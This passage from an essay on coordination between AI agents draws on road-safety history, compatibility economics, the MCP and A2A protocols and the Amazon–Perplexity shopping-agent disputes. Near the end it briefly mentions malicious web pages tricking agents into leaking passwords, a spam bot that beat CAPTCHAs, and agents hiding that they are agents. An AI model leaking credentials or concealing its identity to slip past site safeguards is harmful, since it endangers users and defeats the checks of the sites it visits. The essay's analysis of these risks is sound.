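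Some historians would find this account too suspicious. Norton cites an older view that Americans preferred cars and rebuilt their cities to accommodate them. The Cincinnati vote gives that view some support, since even a well-funded campaign can't easily produce a landslide. But children couldn't vote, and the people most likely to die under the new rules didn't write them.

A convention that cars drive slowly and pedestrians walk freely can prevent collisions, and so can one that cars drive fast and pedestrians take care. Drivers give something up under the first and pedestrians under the second, so they were in a mixed-motive setting even though neither wanted a crash. In the 1920s, the choice between these conventions depended on who counted the crashes, who wrote the traffic code and who could afford publicity. The feedback argument leaves this out by assuming that everyone wants to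 repair a failure. If a large platform's agents clash with those of small suppliers, the suppliers may have to make the changes, and the falling number of failures will look like a success for everyone.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Several things helped drivers learn, and AI agents share only some of them.

Drivers bear much of the risk of their own mistakes. A software agent bears none, so the comparison with driving depends on who is harmed when the agent fails. If two purchasing agents misread each other and an order falls through, both principals suffer, much as two drivers do in a collision, and both will complain to the companies that supplied the agents. But if the order was for a hospital's medicine, the patients who go without it hired neither agent. They are in the position of pedestrians, whom drivers' self-interest protected least and who relied most on the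 law.

Road crashes are also frequent, and people can learn from many that do far less harm than the worst. The federal road-safety agency's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (NHTSA, 2026) estimates 2.42 million injuries that year, about 60 for every death. Everyday mistakes between agents, such as double bookings and wrong delivery dates, may well follow the same pattern, in which case companies would probably learn to prevent them. Severe failures may not follow this pattern, and some may be too rare to learn from.

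A crash also usually stays local. It blocks one road while other traffic keeps moving, and one driver's error does not cause many others to make the same error at the same time. Copies of one AI model can all make the same mistake at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco left many robotaxis stuck. Failures of AI agents therefore tend to stay local only when they are independent of one another.

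It is harder to say whether agents' failures are visible. A misunderstood order doesn't block a road, but software can record every message and action, which is more than the committee of 1926 had to work with. Engineers with both sides' records could replay a failure step by step. But each company normally holds only its own records, and Graham's crash forms show the risk of letting an industry decide what its records mean. A record of failures is also of limited use without a count of encounters. Americans could not tell whether driving was getting safer per mile until somebody estimated the miles driven.

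People react to traffic in much the same way, so findings from a few people can be applied to millions. Before the switch, Swedish researchers photographed pedestrians at the kerb and found that 70 per cent looked right before stepping off, while only 15 per cent looked left. The authorities then knew what mistake to expect across the country. Agents built on one model may be even more alike than people are. But agents from different companies may follow opposite conventions, as Hayler and colleagues found, so a lesson from one company's agents may be wrong for another's.

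The largest difference may be the pace of change. The drafters of the Uniform Vehicle Code could expect that ten years later drivers would have the same eyes and reflexes and cars would work in much the same way. Even a simple redesign took years to spread. Ford's Model T put the driver on the left in 1908, and other American carmakers had followed by 1915. AI companies replace their models far more often, and a new model may not keep the habits that helped its predecessor coordinate well. Torges hopes that a fix will carry over to later systems, but that was a much safer assumption for cars than it is for AI. Companies could improve the odds by writing the convention into a standard and testing every new model against it, instead of relying on each model to learn it again.

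A company can update all of its AI agents at once, which makes changing a rule easier than it was with Swedish drivers. If Sweden's two million vehicles had all run on software from five companies, the switch to driving on the right would have needed five updates and no volunteers at the crossings, and a reliable program would not have gone back to the left on a quiet road. A company can also use one agent's mistake to correct all its other agents within days, whereas a human driver who has a near-collision teaches almost nobody.

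The five companies would still have had to agree on which side to drive on and exactly when to switch. If three updated on Sunday and two on Monday, the roads would have been far more dangerous in between than under either rule. Sweden's parliament set the date for its switch, but no parliament has authority over all the companies whose agents meet online. A faulty update would also reach every vehicle as quickly as a good one. Fast updates therefore remove most of the work of changing a convention, but they make agreement on timing more important.

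Simulation should help too. The Swedes used it to test a few questions about a single switch, whereas AI companies can run agents against each other millions of times before releasing them. Some of the learning could then happen before failures can hurt people. But simulation works only to the extent that the simulated agents resemble the ones they will meet in the real world, which is difficult to arrange when those agents belong to a competitor.

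The driving record supports a weaker form of the feedback argument. Correction worked, but it took decades, during which perhaps two million people died in one country, and it involved governments collecting data, writing common rules and setting standards. AI companies could repair ordinary, visible mismatches much faster. The record gives less reason to expect repairs where the harm falls on outsiders, or where rival fleets have already settled on different conventions and have to change together. The Swedish estimates, which rose from 16 million to 600 million kronor in 24 years, are a reason to settle shared rules before many agents depend on incompatible ones.

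## Do rival firms profit from making their agents compatible?

No common authority can make all AI companies change their rules on the same date. According to the profit argument, they don't need one, because customers will pay more for an agent that works with other companies' agents. Economists have studied compatibility since the 1980s, mostly with telephones, computers and video recorders in mind. They have found that rival companies often profit from it, but usually by less than society gains, and that a dominant company may lose money.

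Customers want compatibility because of network effects. Some are direct, as with a telephone, which is more useful when more people have one. Others are indirect. Software companies write more programs for a computer that sells well, so its owners benefit from one another even if they never deal with each other. An AI purchasing agent could have both kinds. It would be more useful if it could order from more suppliers' agents, and developers would build more tools for it if it had many users. Compatibility determines how large the network is. If two telephone companies connect their systems, each company's customers can also reach the other's.

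### Two equal companies

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modeled how firms choose whether to make their products compatible, and economists still use the model as a starting point. A buyer values a product at *r* + *v*(*y*). The first term, *r*, is what the product is worth to that buyer without a network, minus the cost of making it. It varies across buyers, with values spread evenly below a maximum of *A*. The second term, *v*(*y*), is the value of belonging to a network of *y* users, and it is the same for everyone.

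Buyers first form expectations about how large each network will be. The companies then choose how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations are correct. If the companies sell *z* units in total, the price must fall until exactly *z* people want to buy, which gives a price of *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*. A company that sells slightly more earns the price on the extra sales but lowers the price of the *x* units it already sells. These effects balance when the price equals *x*, so each company's profit is *x*². The keenest buyer values the product at *z* more than the price, the last buyer values it at exactly the price, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Consumer surplus, the total that buyers gain beyond what they pay, is therefore *z*²/2.

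Suppose two companies sell purchasing agents, with *A* = 1 and *v*(*y*) = 0.5*y* over the relevant range. If the agents are incompatible, each company's network has only its own *x* customers, so *x* = 1 + 0.5*x* − 2*x*, which gives *x* = 0.4. If they are compatible, both companies' customers share a network of 2*x*, so *x* = 1 + 0.5(2*x*) − 2*x*, which gives *x* = 0.5.

| | Incompatible | Compatible | Change |
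|---|---|---|---|
| Output of each company | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Price | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Profit of each company | 0.16 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| Joint profit | 0.32 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.32 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| Total gain to society | 0.64 | 1.00 | +0.36 |

If making their agents compatible costs the two companies 0.25 in total, society would come out 0.11 ahead, but the companies would lose 0.07 between them, so they leave the agents incompatible. Profit gives them a reason to make the agents compatible at any cost below 0.18, but not at a cost between 0.18 and 0.36, even though society would still gain.

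The gap exists because the companies can't charge buyers for the whole improvement. The network benefit to an existing customer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the price rises by only 0.1, and the customer keeps the rest. Katz and Shapiro prove more generally that full compatibility always increases total sales, and so always benefits buyers, if it has a one-off cost that doesn't depend on sales. Companies acting together will therefore never pay for full compatibility when it isn't worth the cost to society, but they may decline to pay for it when it is.

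This problem isn't limited to networks. Katz and Shapiro point out that a monopolist may fail to offer a useful product for the same reason, if it can't charge each buyer what the product is worth to them. Markets probably leave many worthwhile improvements unmade. Compatibility faces a further obstacle because, unlike longer battery life, it also improves the competitor's product.

### When one company dominates

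Compatibility gives a small company's customers access to a large company's network, and the large company gets little in return. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of network effects, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) call this levelling. It matters most when buyers expect one company to win.

In a variant of the example, the network benefit rises quickly and then levels off at 1.4 once a network has one unit of users. Everyone expects an established company to take the whole market and a newcomer to sell nothing. If the products are incompatible, these expectations are self-fulfilling. The established company sells 1.2 units, and the newcomer, with no network to offer, couldn't sell its product even at cost. If the products are compatible, the companies share one network and sell 0.8 units each.

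| | Incompatible | Compatible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established company's profit | 1.44 | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| Newcomer's profit | 0 | 0.64 | +0.64 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.72 | 1.28 | +0.56 |
| Total gain to society | 2.16 | 2.56 | +0.40 |

The established company would refuse compatibility here even if it were free, although society would gain. It can be in this position simply because buyers expect it to win, even if its product is no better and its costs are no lower.

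Farrell and Klemperer give examples of companies that resisted compatibility with their rivals. The Bell telephone company declined to connect with new independent companies after its early patents ran out, and AOL kept its instant messaging service separate from its rivals'. The makers of WordPerfect sought compatibility when WordStar was the leading word processor, then resisted it once they were ahead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how an AI developer could similarly prevent its agents' reputation scores from working elsewhere, much as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google.

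Small companies can have the opposite bias. In the example above, suppose the newcomer can build an adapter, a device or program that makes its product work with the established company's network without that company's help. If the adapter costs 0.50, the newcomer will build it to gain 0.64. But society gains only 0.40 before paying for the adapter, so it ends up 0.10 worse off. Much of the newcomer's profit comes from customers it takes from the established company, which doesn't benefit society. Katz and Shapiro show that groups of companies may also pay too much to adopt a standard that leaves others out, because they ignore the losses of the companies outside it.

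Dominance may not last. Katz and Shapiro's model covers a single period, but Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modelled companies that compete over many periods. If network effects are not too strong, companies that start at similar sizes choose compatibility. If one gets far enough ahead to abandon compatibility, the smaller company cuts its prices to catch up, and once the gap has narrowed, both want compatibility again. If this is right, the WordPerfect pattern would be temporary. Farrell and Klemperer are less hopeful, because buyers often expect past winners to keep winning, and an entrant then has to be much better before anybody switches.

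### Harm to other people

Neither example counts the effects on people who buy nothing. Hospital delivery robots from two companies will meet in the corridor even if their makers haven't planned for it. Suppose their clashes delay patients' medicine at a cost of 0.10, and compatibility would prevent this. In the example with two equal companies, society's gain from compatibility then rises from 0.36 to 0.46, while the companies' joint gain stays at 0.18. The range of costs at which compatibility is worthwhile for society but unprofitable for the companies grows by more than half.

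Harm to bystanders widens the gap only if compatibility reduces total harm. Compatibility raises total sales from 0.8 to 1.0, so total harm falls only if the harm per robot falls by more than a fifth. A law that made the companies pay for the harm would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount they could pay.

The harm can also fall on a competitor's customers, in which case a company may profit from causing it. Nagler's *Negative Externalities, Network Effects, and Compatibility* gives the example of sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which protect their own occupants in a crash but endanger people in ordinary cars. Each SUV sold makes a car slightly more dangerous to drive, which gives the next buyer a reason to choose an SUV. This is a network effect in which a product gains users because the alternative gets worse. A delivery robot that never gave way to other makes could have the same effect,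 because the more of these robots a hospital had, the slower every other make would seem.

In Nagler's model, every buyer chooses one of two products, and the maker of one can pay to make it more harmful to users of the other. Nagler finds that the maker chooses too much harm when the two companies are close in size, unless harm is so expensive to cause that it chooses none. When there are as many SUVs as cars, for example, making SUVs more dangerous to car drivers wins the most extra customers. It also does the most damage then, because SUVs and cars meet most often, just as mismatches would have peaked halfway through a gradual switch in Sweden.

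When the companies differ greatly in size, the maker may cause too little harm by Nagler's measure. If nearly everyone drives an SUV, making SUVs more dangerous to others pushes some of the remaining car drivers to switch, and collisions between the two types become rarer. If SUVs are rare, the extra danger widens the price gap between the two types, and SUV sales can fall by enough to leave society better off. In Katz and Shapiro's model, large companies resist compatibility too much, so the two models agree about companies of similar size but differ about dominant ones.

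Nagler's finding about unequal companies is a weak guide to policy. Injuries are useful in the model because they push everybody to buy the same product, and a regulator could do that without injuring anyone. The model also lets every victim escape by switching products, which a pedestrian or a patient cannot do. Nagler's result for companies of similar size is more worrying for the profit argument, because a maker may pay to increase the harm. In Katz and Shapiro's model, equal companies gain from compatibility and merely invest too little in it.

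### Payments, adapters and large customers

Companies can overcome these obstacles in several ways. One company can pay another to accept compatibility, for instance through a licence fee. In the original example, with *v*(*y*) = 0.5*y*, suppose one company starts with 0.5 units of customers who have already paid. Compatibility would reduce its profit from 0.49 to 0.39 and raise its rival's from 0.04 to 0.39. If the rival paid it anything between 0.10 and 0.35, both would earn more than they would without compatibility.

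In the example with a dominant company, the newcomer gains 0.64 from compatibility and the established company loses 0.80, so no payment between them can leave both better off. Even where payments do work, the companies don't take buyers' gains into account when they bargain. A fee on each unit sold can also act as a hidden cartel, because it gives every company a reason to sell less and charge more.

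A firm can use an adapter to make its product work with a rival's without the rival's consent. In the 1960s Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM machines. Farrell and Klemperer note that a company can resist adapters with patents, or by keeping the workings of its product secret and changing them often. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents will get around most of these defences. An agent can translate between data formats, and if a company offers no connection for programs, the agent can use its website as a person would. Marro and Torr report that agents' success rate on a set of web tasks rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, compared with 78.24 per cent for people.

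If adapters become that cheap, dominant companies will find it much harder to shut others out. Marro and Torr concede several problems, though. An agent that mismatches two data formats can corrupt records without anyone noticing, and a small change to a website can break the connection. Website owners already use a tool that leads suspected AI visitors through decoy pages full of nonsense. Customers could also come to depend on the company that supplies the agent instead of the one that runs the website.

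Large customers may do more for compatibility than payments or adapters. A hospital that owns both makes of robot suffers most of the harm when they jam, and it can refuse to buy more until the makers fix the problem. In the example with a dominant company, buyers gain 0.56 from compatibility and the newcomer gains 0.64, so together they could afford to cover the established company's loss. Thousands of small buyers would struggle to organise such a deal, but one large buyer could negotiate it. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that governments might sensibly reject a cheaper closed product if buying an open one would help future competition. But they note that large buyers often accept discounts for buying from only one company, which works against compatibility.

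Companies can also reach compatibility in other ways. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four: adopters choose separately and end up with the same technology, companies negotiate in a standards body, everyone follows a leader, or users rely on converters or on several products at once. Each takes time and money, and the choice affects later competition. For example, a leader can keep two robot makers from changing their rules at the same time, but it may also gain power over everyone who follows.

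### Economists who doubt the problem

Some economists think this overstates market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis (1994), in *Network Externality*, call such failures "theoretically fragile and empirically undocumented". They accept that products often become more useful as more people use them, but deny that markets generally handle this badly.

Their argument depends partly on ownership. When anybody may fish in a lake, too many people do, because each ignores how much their catch reduces everyone else's. A single owner would charge for access and limit the numbers. In a companion paper, Margolis and Liebowitz apply this reasoning in reverse to a network that improves as people join. Its owner can charge every member more as the network grows, and so has a reason to keep the price low enough to attract new members. If all members are identical, the owner chooses the network size that is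 best for society.

A company can charge its customers for the benefit of compatibility within its own network. When compatibility extends across two companies' networks, part of the benefit goes to a rival's customers, and neither owner can charge them for it. Buyers also differ in how much they are willing to pay, so a single price leaves much of the gain with the keener ones. This is why, in the worked example, the companies' profit from compatibility still falls short of its total benefit, even though each company owns its network completely.

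Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that people who deal with each other regularly will choose compatible products, because they know who is affected and can agree on who should change. Grandparents who want tapes of their grandchildren will buy the kind of video recorder that the parents own, and companies that do a lot of business together choose products that work together.

That seems right for a manufacturer and its main suppliers, whose agents may exchange orders every day. It is less convincing for agents that meet only once, as in zero-shot coordination. A traveller's agent and a small hotel's agent have no earlier dealings to build on and little reason to invest in later ones.

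Other economists argue that incompatibility can be good for society. *Compatibility and Market Structure for Network Goods* models a market with strong network effects, where society's total gain is highest under a monopoly and falls with each new company. *Platform competition, compatibility, and social efficiency* models platforms that bring two groups of users together, and finds that incompatibility gives the larger total gain when the platforms are similar. Farrell and Klemperer add that incompatible companies may compete harder, because each is trying to win the whole market. A company may also invest less in building a network if its rivals can use it for free.

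Closed systems can also protect customers. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes walled gardens, in which a company lets its agents deal only with agents it has approved. The company could filter out fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes. But if someone used one assistant at work and another at home, the two might not be able to coordinate. If a single walled garden took over the market, there would be no other makes of agent to clash with, but every customer would be exposed to the same faults.

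Farrell and Klemperer trace much of this disagreement to different views of how well buyers coordinate. Incompatible companies have to compete hard for buyers who can move together to the best offer, but the leading company can offer less and still keep buyers who mostly follow past winners. They conclude that "firms probably seek incompatibility too often", and they prefer policies that help companies connect, such as a right to build compatible products, to government orders to adopt a particular standard.

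### Connecting agents and making them behave

Several assumptions of these models fit AI agents only loosely. In Katz and Shapiro's model, each buyer chooses one product, but a business can run agents from several companies and use whichever works with a given supplier, which makes it harder for one company to dominate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can fill an empty marketplace at almost no cost, so a large network protects its owner only if its activity is hard to simulate and to move elsewhere. If so, dominant companies would have less reason to resist compatibility, but customers would also have less reason to pay for it.

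The assumption of a one-off cost also looks doubtful, because companies would have to repeat their tests whenever one of them replaced its model. If twelve companies test their agents in pairs, they have 66 pairs to check, and each new release requires eleven more tests. A common standard would cut that to one test per release, making compatibility cheaper and more likely to be profitable.

A more basic difficulty is that these models mostly concern message compatibility, not behavioural compatibility. In Katz and Shapiro's model, network value depends only on how many users a product can reach. The model assumes that a telephone call does what both callers expect once they are connected. Nagler's model comes closer because it includes harm between products, but the maker chooses that harm deliberately, whereas nobody chooses the harm caused by miscoordination.

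Buyers can also judge an agent's connections more easily than its behaviour. A company can advertise how many suppliers' agents its own agent can reach, and a customer can check. It is much harder to tell before buying how the agent will act with an unfamiliar partner, and customers won't pay extra for a quality they can't recognise. Common failures would still show up in reviews and complaints, so companies would have good reason to fix them.

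Connecting the agents also creates new chances for them to clash. In the example with two equal companies, customers of different companies can't deal with each other while the products are incompatible. Once the products connect, half of all deals are between the two companies' agents if customers deal at random. The companies profit from those deals as long as most of them go well. If one deal in 10,000 failed and lost 100 times the usual gain, the average gain would fall by about 1 per cent, which few buyers would notice when choosing an agent.

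## What have AI companies done so far to make their agents work together?

If buyers can judge an agent's connections but not its behaviour, companies will probably spend heavily on connecting their agents and much less on making them act compatibly. What they did from late 2024 to the end of 2026 fits that prediction fairly well. Rival companies adopted a common way of exchanging messages within about a year. They have agreed on much less about how agents should act after receiving a message, and Amazon has kept some other companies' agents out of its store.

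### Two protocols

Connecting an AI system to an outside program used to take custom work. A developer who wanted a model to read a company's calendar wrote a connector for that model and that calendar, and every other pairing needed its own. Ten AI products and 100 tools could need 1,000 connectors. If they all follow the same protocol, each product and tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools. A tool's owner runs a small program called a server, which sends the AI application a list of the tool's functions and the information each one needs. The model chooses a function from the list. The application then sends the request in a fixed format, and the server carries it out and returns the result. For example, a calendar's server might offer one function that finds free times and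 another that adds an appointment.

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. Each agent publishes a "card", a short file listing its skills, its address and how other agents should prove who they are. Another agent reads the card and sends a request, which can open a task. The agent doing the work reports the task's status, such as in progress, waiting for more information or finished. It doesn't have to reveal which model it runs on or how it reasons. Marro and Torr describe A2A and MCP as complementary. A traveller's assistant could use MCP to check the traveller's calendar and A2A to ask a hotel's agent for a room.

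MCP spread quickly. By December 2025, its software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month and 10,000 servers were active, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The download figure probably overstates use, because automated systems often download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program. It also doesn't show how many MCP connections link one company's agent to another's.

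The list of products that support MCP is better evidence for the profit argument. It includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, so Anthropic's main competitors adopted its protocol without being legally required to. Each gained access to tools that other people had already connected. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts that companies of similar size will adopt a shared standard, because they gain from sharing a network.

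### Who controls the protocols

A company that adopts a rival's protocol risks having the owner later change it to suit the owner's products. Marro and Torr raise this concern about Google's A2A and Anthropic's MCP. Both companies have responded by giving up control. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects shared by many companies. Anthropic gave MCP to a new fund within the foundation in December 2025.

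The new fund, called the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), started with projects from three companies. Besides MCP, it received goose, an agent program from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructing agents that write software. It later announced 97 new members.

Neutral ownership doesn't give everyone an equal say. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that eight companies each paid $350,000 for the top level of membership: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This gives them "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". A small hotel chain whose agents follow the protocol will probably have less influence over it. Pedestrians had a similar but worse problem when car interests drafted the Los Angeles traffic code. The membership fees total $2.8 million, which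 is very little for companies of this size, so they are weak evidence of how much the companies value compatibility.

### Too many standards

Companies have also kept adding protocols. Yuan and colleagues compared 18. In September 2025 alone, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent buy from a shop, and Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records to show what a buyer has authorised. Other projects cover how agents find each other or prove their identity. Some of these protocols do different jobs and can work together, but a small shop may have to support several to reach every customer's agent.

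Marro and Torr recommend translators between A2A, MCP and future protocols, so that agents can still connect if the market splits between protocols. They also want companies, academics and open-source developers to maintain the specifications together. They name four places where this could happen, including a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages, though separate groups could produce competing standards.

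Governments can also choose a standard. China issued seven national standards for AI agents in June 2026. Unlike a foundation, a government can make a standard compulsory at home or require it in the software it buys. But agents deal across borders as easily as within them, and if other countries choose different standards, agents that work together within one country could fail to work with agents from another.

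### Two agents that understand each other and still fail

Suppose a hospital uses one company's agent in its pharmacy and another company's agent on a ward. Both agents detect that saline is running low, and the hospital wants exactly one order for 200 bags. At the same moment, each agent sends the other a request to place the order. Each agent receives the request in the right format and interprets it correctly.

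Each agent has now asked the other to place the order. If both wait, the ward runs out of saline. If both agree to order, the hospital receives 400 bags. It gets the right amount only if exactly one agent orders. Unlike drivers, the agents need to do different things, so two copies of the same program might do no better than two programs from rival companies.

If two agents each ask the other to do the same job, a one-line rule would settle it, such as giving the job to the agent whose name comes first in the alphabet. The opposite rule would work equally well, as long as the companies choose the same one. A2A could deliver both requests and report the status of both tasks, but it has no rule for deciding which agent should do the job.

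Understanding the messages better wouldn't help either. Marro and Torr use the standard terms syntactic interoperability, for systems that use the same formats and protocols, and semantic interoperability, for systems that also interpret the data in the same way. The hospital's agents have both. They agree on what saline is, how much the hospital needs and what placing an order means, but they haven't agreed on what to do next.

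The main protocols differ in how much they settle about behaviour:

| Protocol | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | How an agent finds and uses a tool | What to do when two agents want to use the same tool for the same job |
| A2A | How agents find each other, hand over a task and report its status | Who takes a job that either could do |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The steps of a purchase between a buyer's agent and a shop | Which agent should buy when a buyer has several |
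| Agent Payments Protocol | How to prove what the buyer authorised | Which authorised purchase to make |
| AGENTS.md | Where a software project's owner writes instructions for agents | What the instructions should be |

MCP has almost no rules for how agents should treat one another, since it connects them to tools. A2A has a few. For example, when an agent reports that it needs more information, both agents know that its partner has to act next. The purchasing protocols go further by fixing the order of the steps. A shop loses money if the buyer's agent treats an order as placed while the shop's system is still waiting for confirmation. Companies seem to have written rules of behaviour where a misunderstanding directly costs them a sale, which gives some support to the profit argument.

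An AGENTS.md file lets a project's owner give the same instructions to every agent that reads it, such as to run certain tests before changing shared code. Similarly, the hospital could tell its ward agent always to leave orders to the pharmacy. This works because the hospital is the principal of both agents. When agents of different principals meet online, there may be nobody who can instruct both.

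It may be too early to expect more. Agents can't clash until they can connect, and engineers may find it easier to write good rules once they have seen some failures. Suitable rules also depend on the job, so a general protocol may be the wrong place for them. A rule for ordering saline wouldn't help two cars at a junction. But in the meantime, MCP and A2A will carry more deals between agents, and neither provides the rule that the hospital's agents lacked.

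### Amazon keeps agents out

Even the agreement on messages has limits. The clearest case is a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company that released a web browser called Comet in 2025. The browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Judge Smith (2026) writes in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

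Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and chose not to include a label that would have let Amazon detect when a user had switched the assistant on and block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also records Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that threatened its advertising. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon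 for Now* (2026) reported.

The appeals court then lifted the order on 4 August. The hacking law applies to a person or company that enters a computer without permission. Judge Smith wrote that the shopper, using the assistant as a tool, was the one entering Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Amazon's reading of the law might also have exposed shoppers to criminal charges for using the browser.

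Smith wrote that the ruling did not create a new legal regime for AI agents and that different facts could lead to a different result. Under the ruling, Amazon can still control access through the terms of service its customers accept.

Amazon has since turned to those terms. On 10 September the appeals court refused its latest request to keep Perplexity out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No court has yet made a final decision on whether a shop can forbid its customers to send an agent.

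### Why a store might refuse a customer's agent

The day before it filed that complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Meta had declined Amazon's request to be removed from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists security, privacy and transparency among Amazon's reasons. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

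Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) points out that retailers like Amazon sell advertisers access to human shoppers and offer those shoppers extra products. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle has no reason to act on the advertisements it sees. Amazon also has a competing shopping assistant, which more than 400 million people used in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

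Amazon's treatment of sellers suggests that these commercial reasons matter. Three days after blocking Muse, it announced a test version of a plugin that lets sellers use its data and advice inside Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). A seller's agent helps stock the store, whereas a shopper's agent might bypass the advertisements. Amazon's cloud division also helps pay for the foundation that maintains MCP. The company supports connections that bring it business and resists those that might take business away, much as Farrell and Klemperer would expect of a market leader.

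The security concerns may still be valid, but in the Perplexity case Smith found Amazon's evidence for them limited. Amazon had also argued that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product for a customer. This complaint is about the assistant's behaviour, which the protocols barely address. Smith considered the harm to Amazon too abstract to justify the order.

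Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found in November that some retail sites accepted shopping agents while others blocked them. Goswami reports that Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported in September that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well as Meta's. Whether to allow agents also matters outside retail, since trade groups for airlines and news publishers filed briefs in the Perplexity case.

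Amazon may yet change its position on outside shopping agents. In October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed them as "not great" (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). On 17 November he said that Amazon might let them back in. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), the condition is that they give users a good experience.

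A condition like that could help with miscoordination. A store that every AI company wants to reach could test each agent before admitting it, and turn away those that abandon orders halfway or buy the same thing twice. This would give companies a strong reason to improve their agents' behaviour. But Amazon would be judging its competitors, and could fail a well-behaved agent for ignoring advertisements.

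These disputes are examples of conflict, because the companies want different things. An agent can't miscoordinate with a store that blocks it, but the customers lose the benefits of the connection.

### Can a company keep agents out?

Marro and Torr argue that agents can get around most such defences. They start with three barriers that have kept digital services apart: connections are expensive to build, large platforms gain from staying closed, and terms of service often forbid automated access.

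Agents lower the first barrier by translating between data formats. A model can work out that "surname" in one format means "family name" in another, then write a program to convert a million more records. Engineers may now need to give only a few instructions to do work that used to take them weeks.

Agents also make it harder for a platform to refuse access, since they can use the website it keeps for people. Marro and Torr expect that sufficiently advanced agents will be able to do anything a person can do on a computer. Models are already getting better at the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines. Amazon and all the major AI companies have released agents that can operate a web browser.

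Marro and Torr conclude that this makes connections between services "effectively unavoidable". The Amazon disputes support part of that claim. Comet could shop on Amazon without the company's consent, and Judge Chesney noted that Amazon employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The August ruling made hacking law a much weaker defence.

Yet Amazon did block Muse, and a platform may be able to deter most of the agents people use even if it can't stop every one. An agent that imitated a person closely enough might get through, but its user would be breaking terms they had accepted and might lose their account. Large AI companies also have more to lose than start-ups. Constantin describes Meta and Amazon as business partners, and Meta may not want to risk that relationship for a shopping feature.

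Marro and Torr acknowledge that success would bring dangers. A malicious web page can trick an agent into giving away a password, and people who only supervise an automated system become worse at stepping in when it fails. The same abilities also help spammers. Akirabot, a program that used OpenAI's models to write its messages, spammed more than 80,000 websites and got past the puzzles meant to stop it.

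One objection Marro and Torr discuss is that governments should simply require platforms to open up, because agents that work around a platform's refusal will remain in a legal grey area. The European Union already requires large messaging services to connect with smaller ones. Marro and Torr agree that laws are necessary, but expect them to arrive after the dominant companies have secured their positions, and think agents can help users in the meantime.

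A second objection is that agents cost platforms money. Platforms pay for the computers that agents use, and agents can reduce their advertising income and avoid paid connections. Marro and Torr accept this and propose that agents respect the same fees and limits as human developers. This concedes a lot, because if agents must pay whatever a platform charges, a dominant platform can keep competitors out by setting a high price.

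For security, they propose that each agent carry a signed document listing what it may do and how often. A separate program would check every action against the document, and another would stop or undo anything the document didn't allow. Such a system could make platforms more willing to admit agents. It would help less in the hospital, where both agents were allowed either to order saline or to wait.

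If platforms and AI companies don't agree on terms of access, agents will have a reason to hide that they are agents, which would make miscoordination harder to avoid. A shop's system that recognised a particular company's agent could follow the convention that agent expects. If the agent passes itself off as a person, the shop will use its convention for people, and the order may go wrong without either company finding out why.

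## Are AI agents getting better at coordinating?

An agent that poses as a person makes coordination harder, but if the capability argument is right, a good enough partner would cope by noticing the mismatch, asking a question, or working out the other side's convention from the first few moves. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by giving language models joint tasks, sometimes with copies of themselves and sometimes with models from other companies.

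### How to measure coordination

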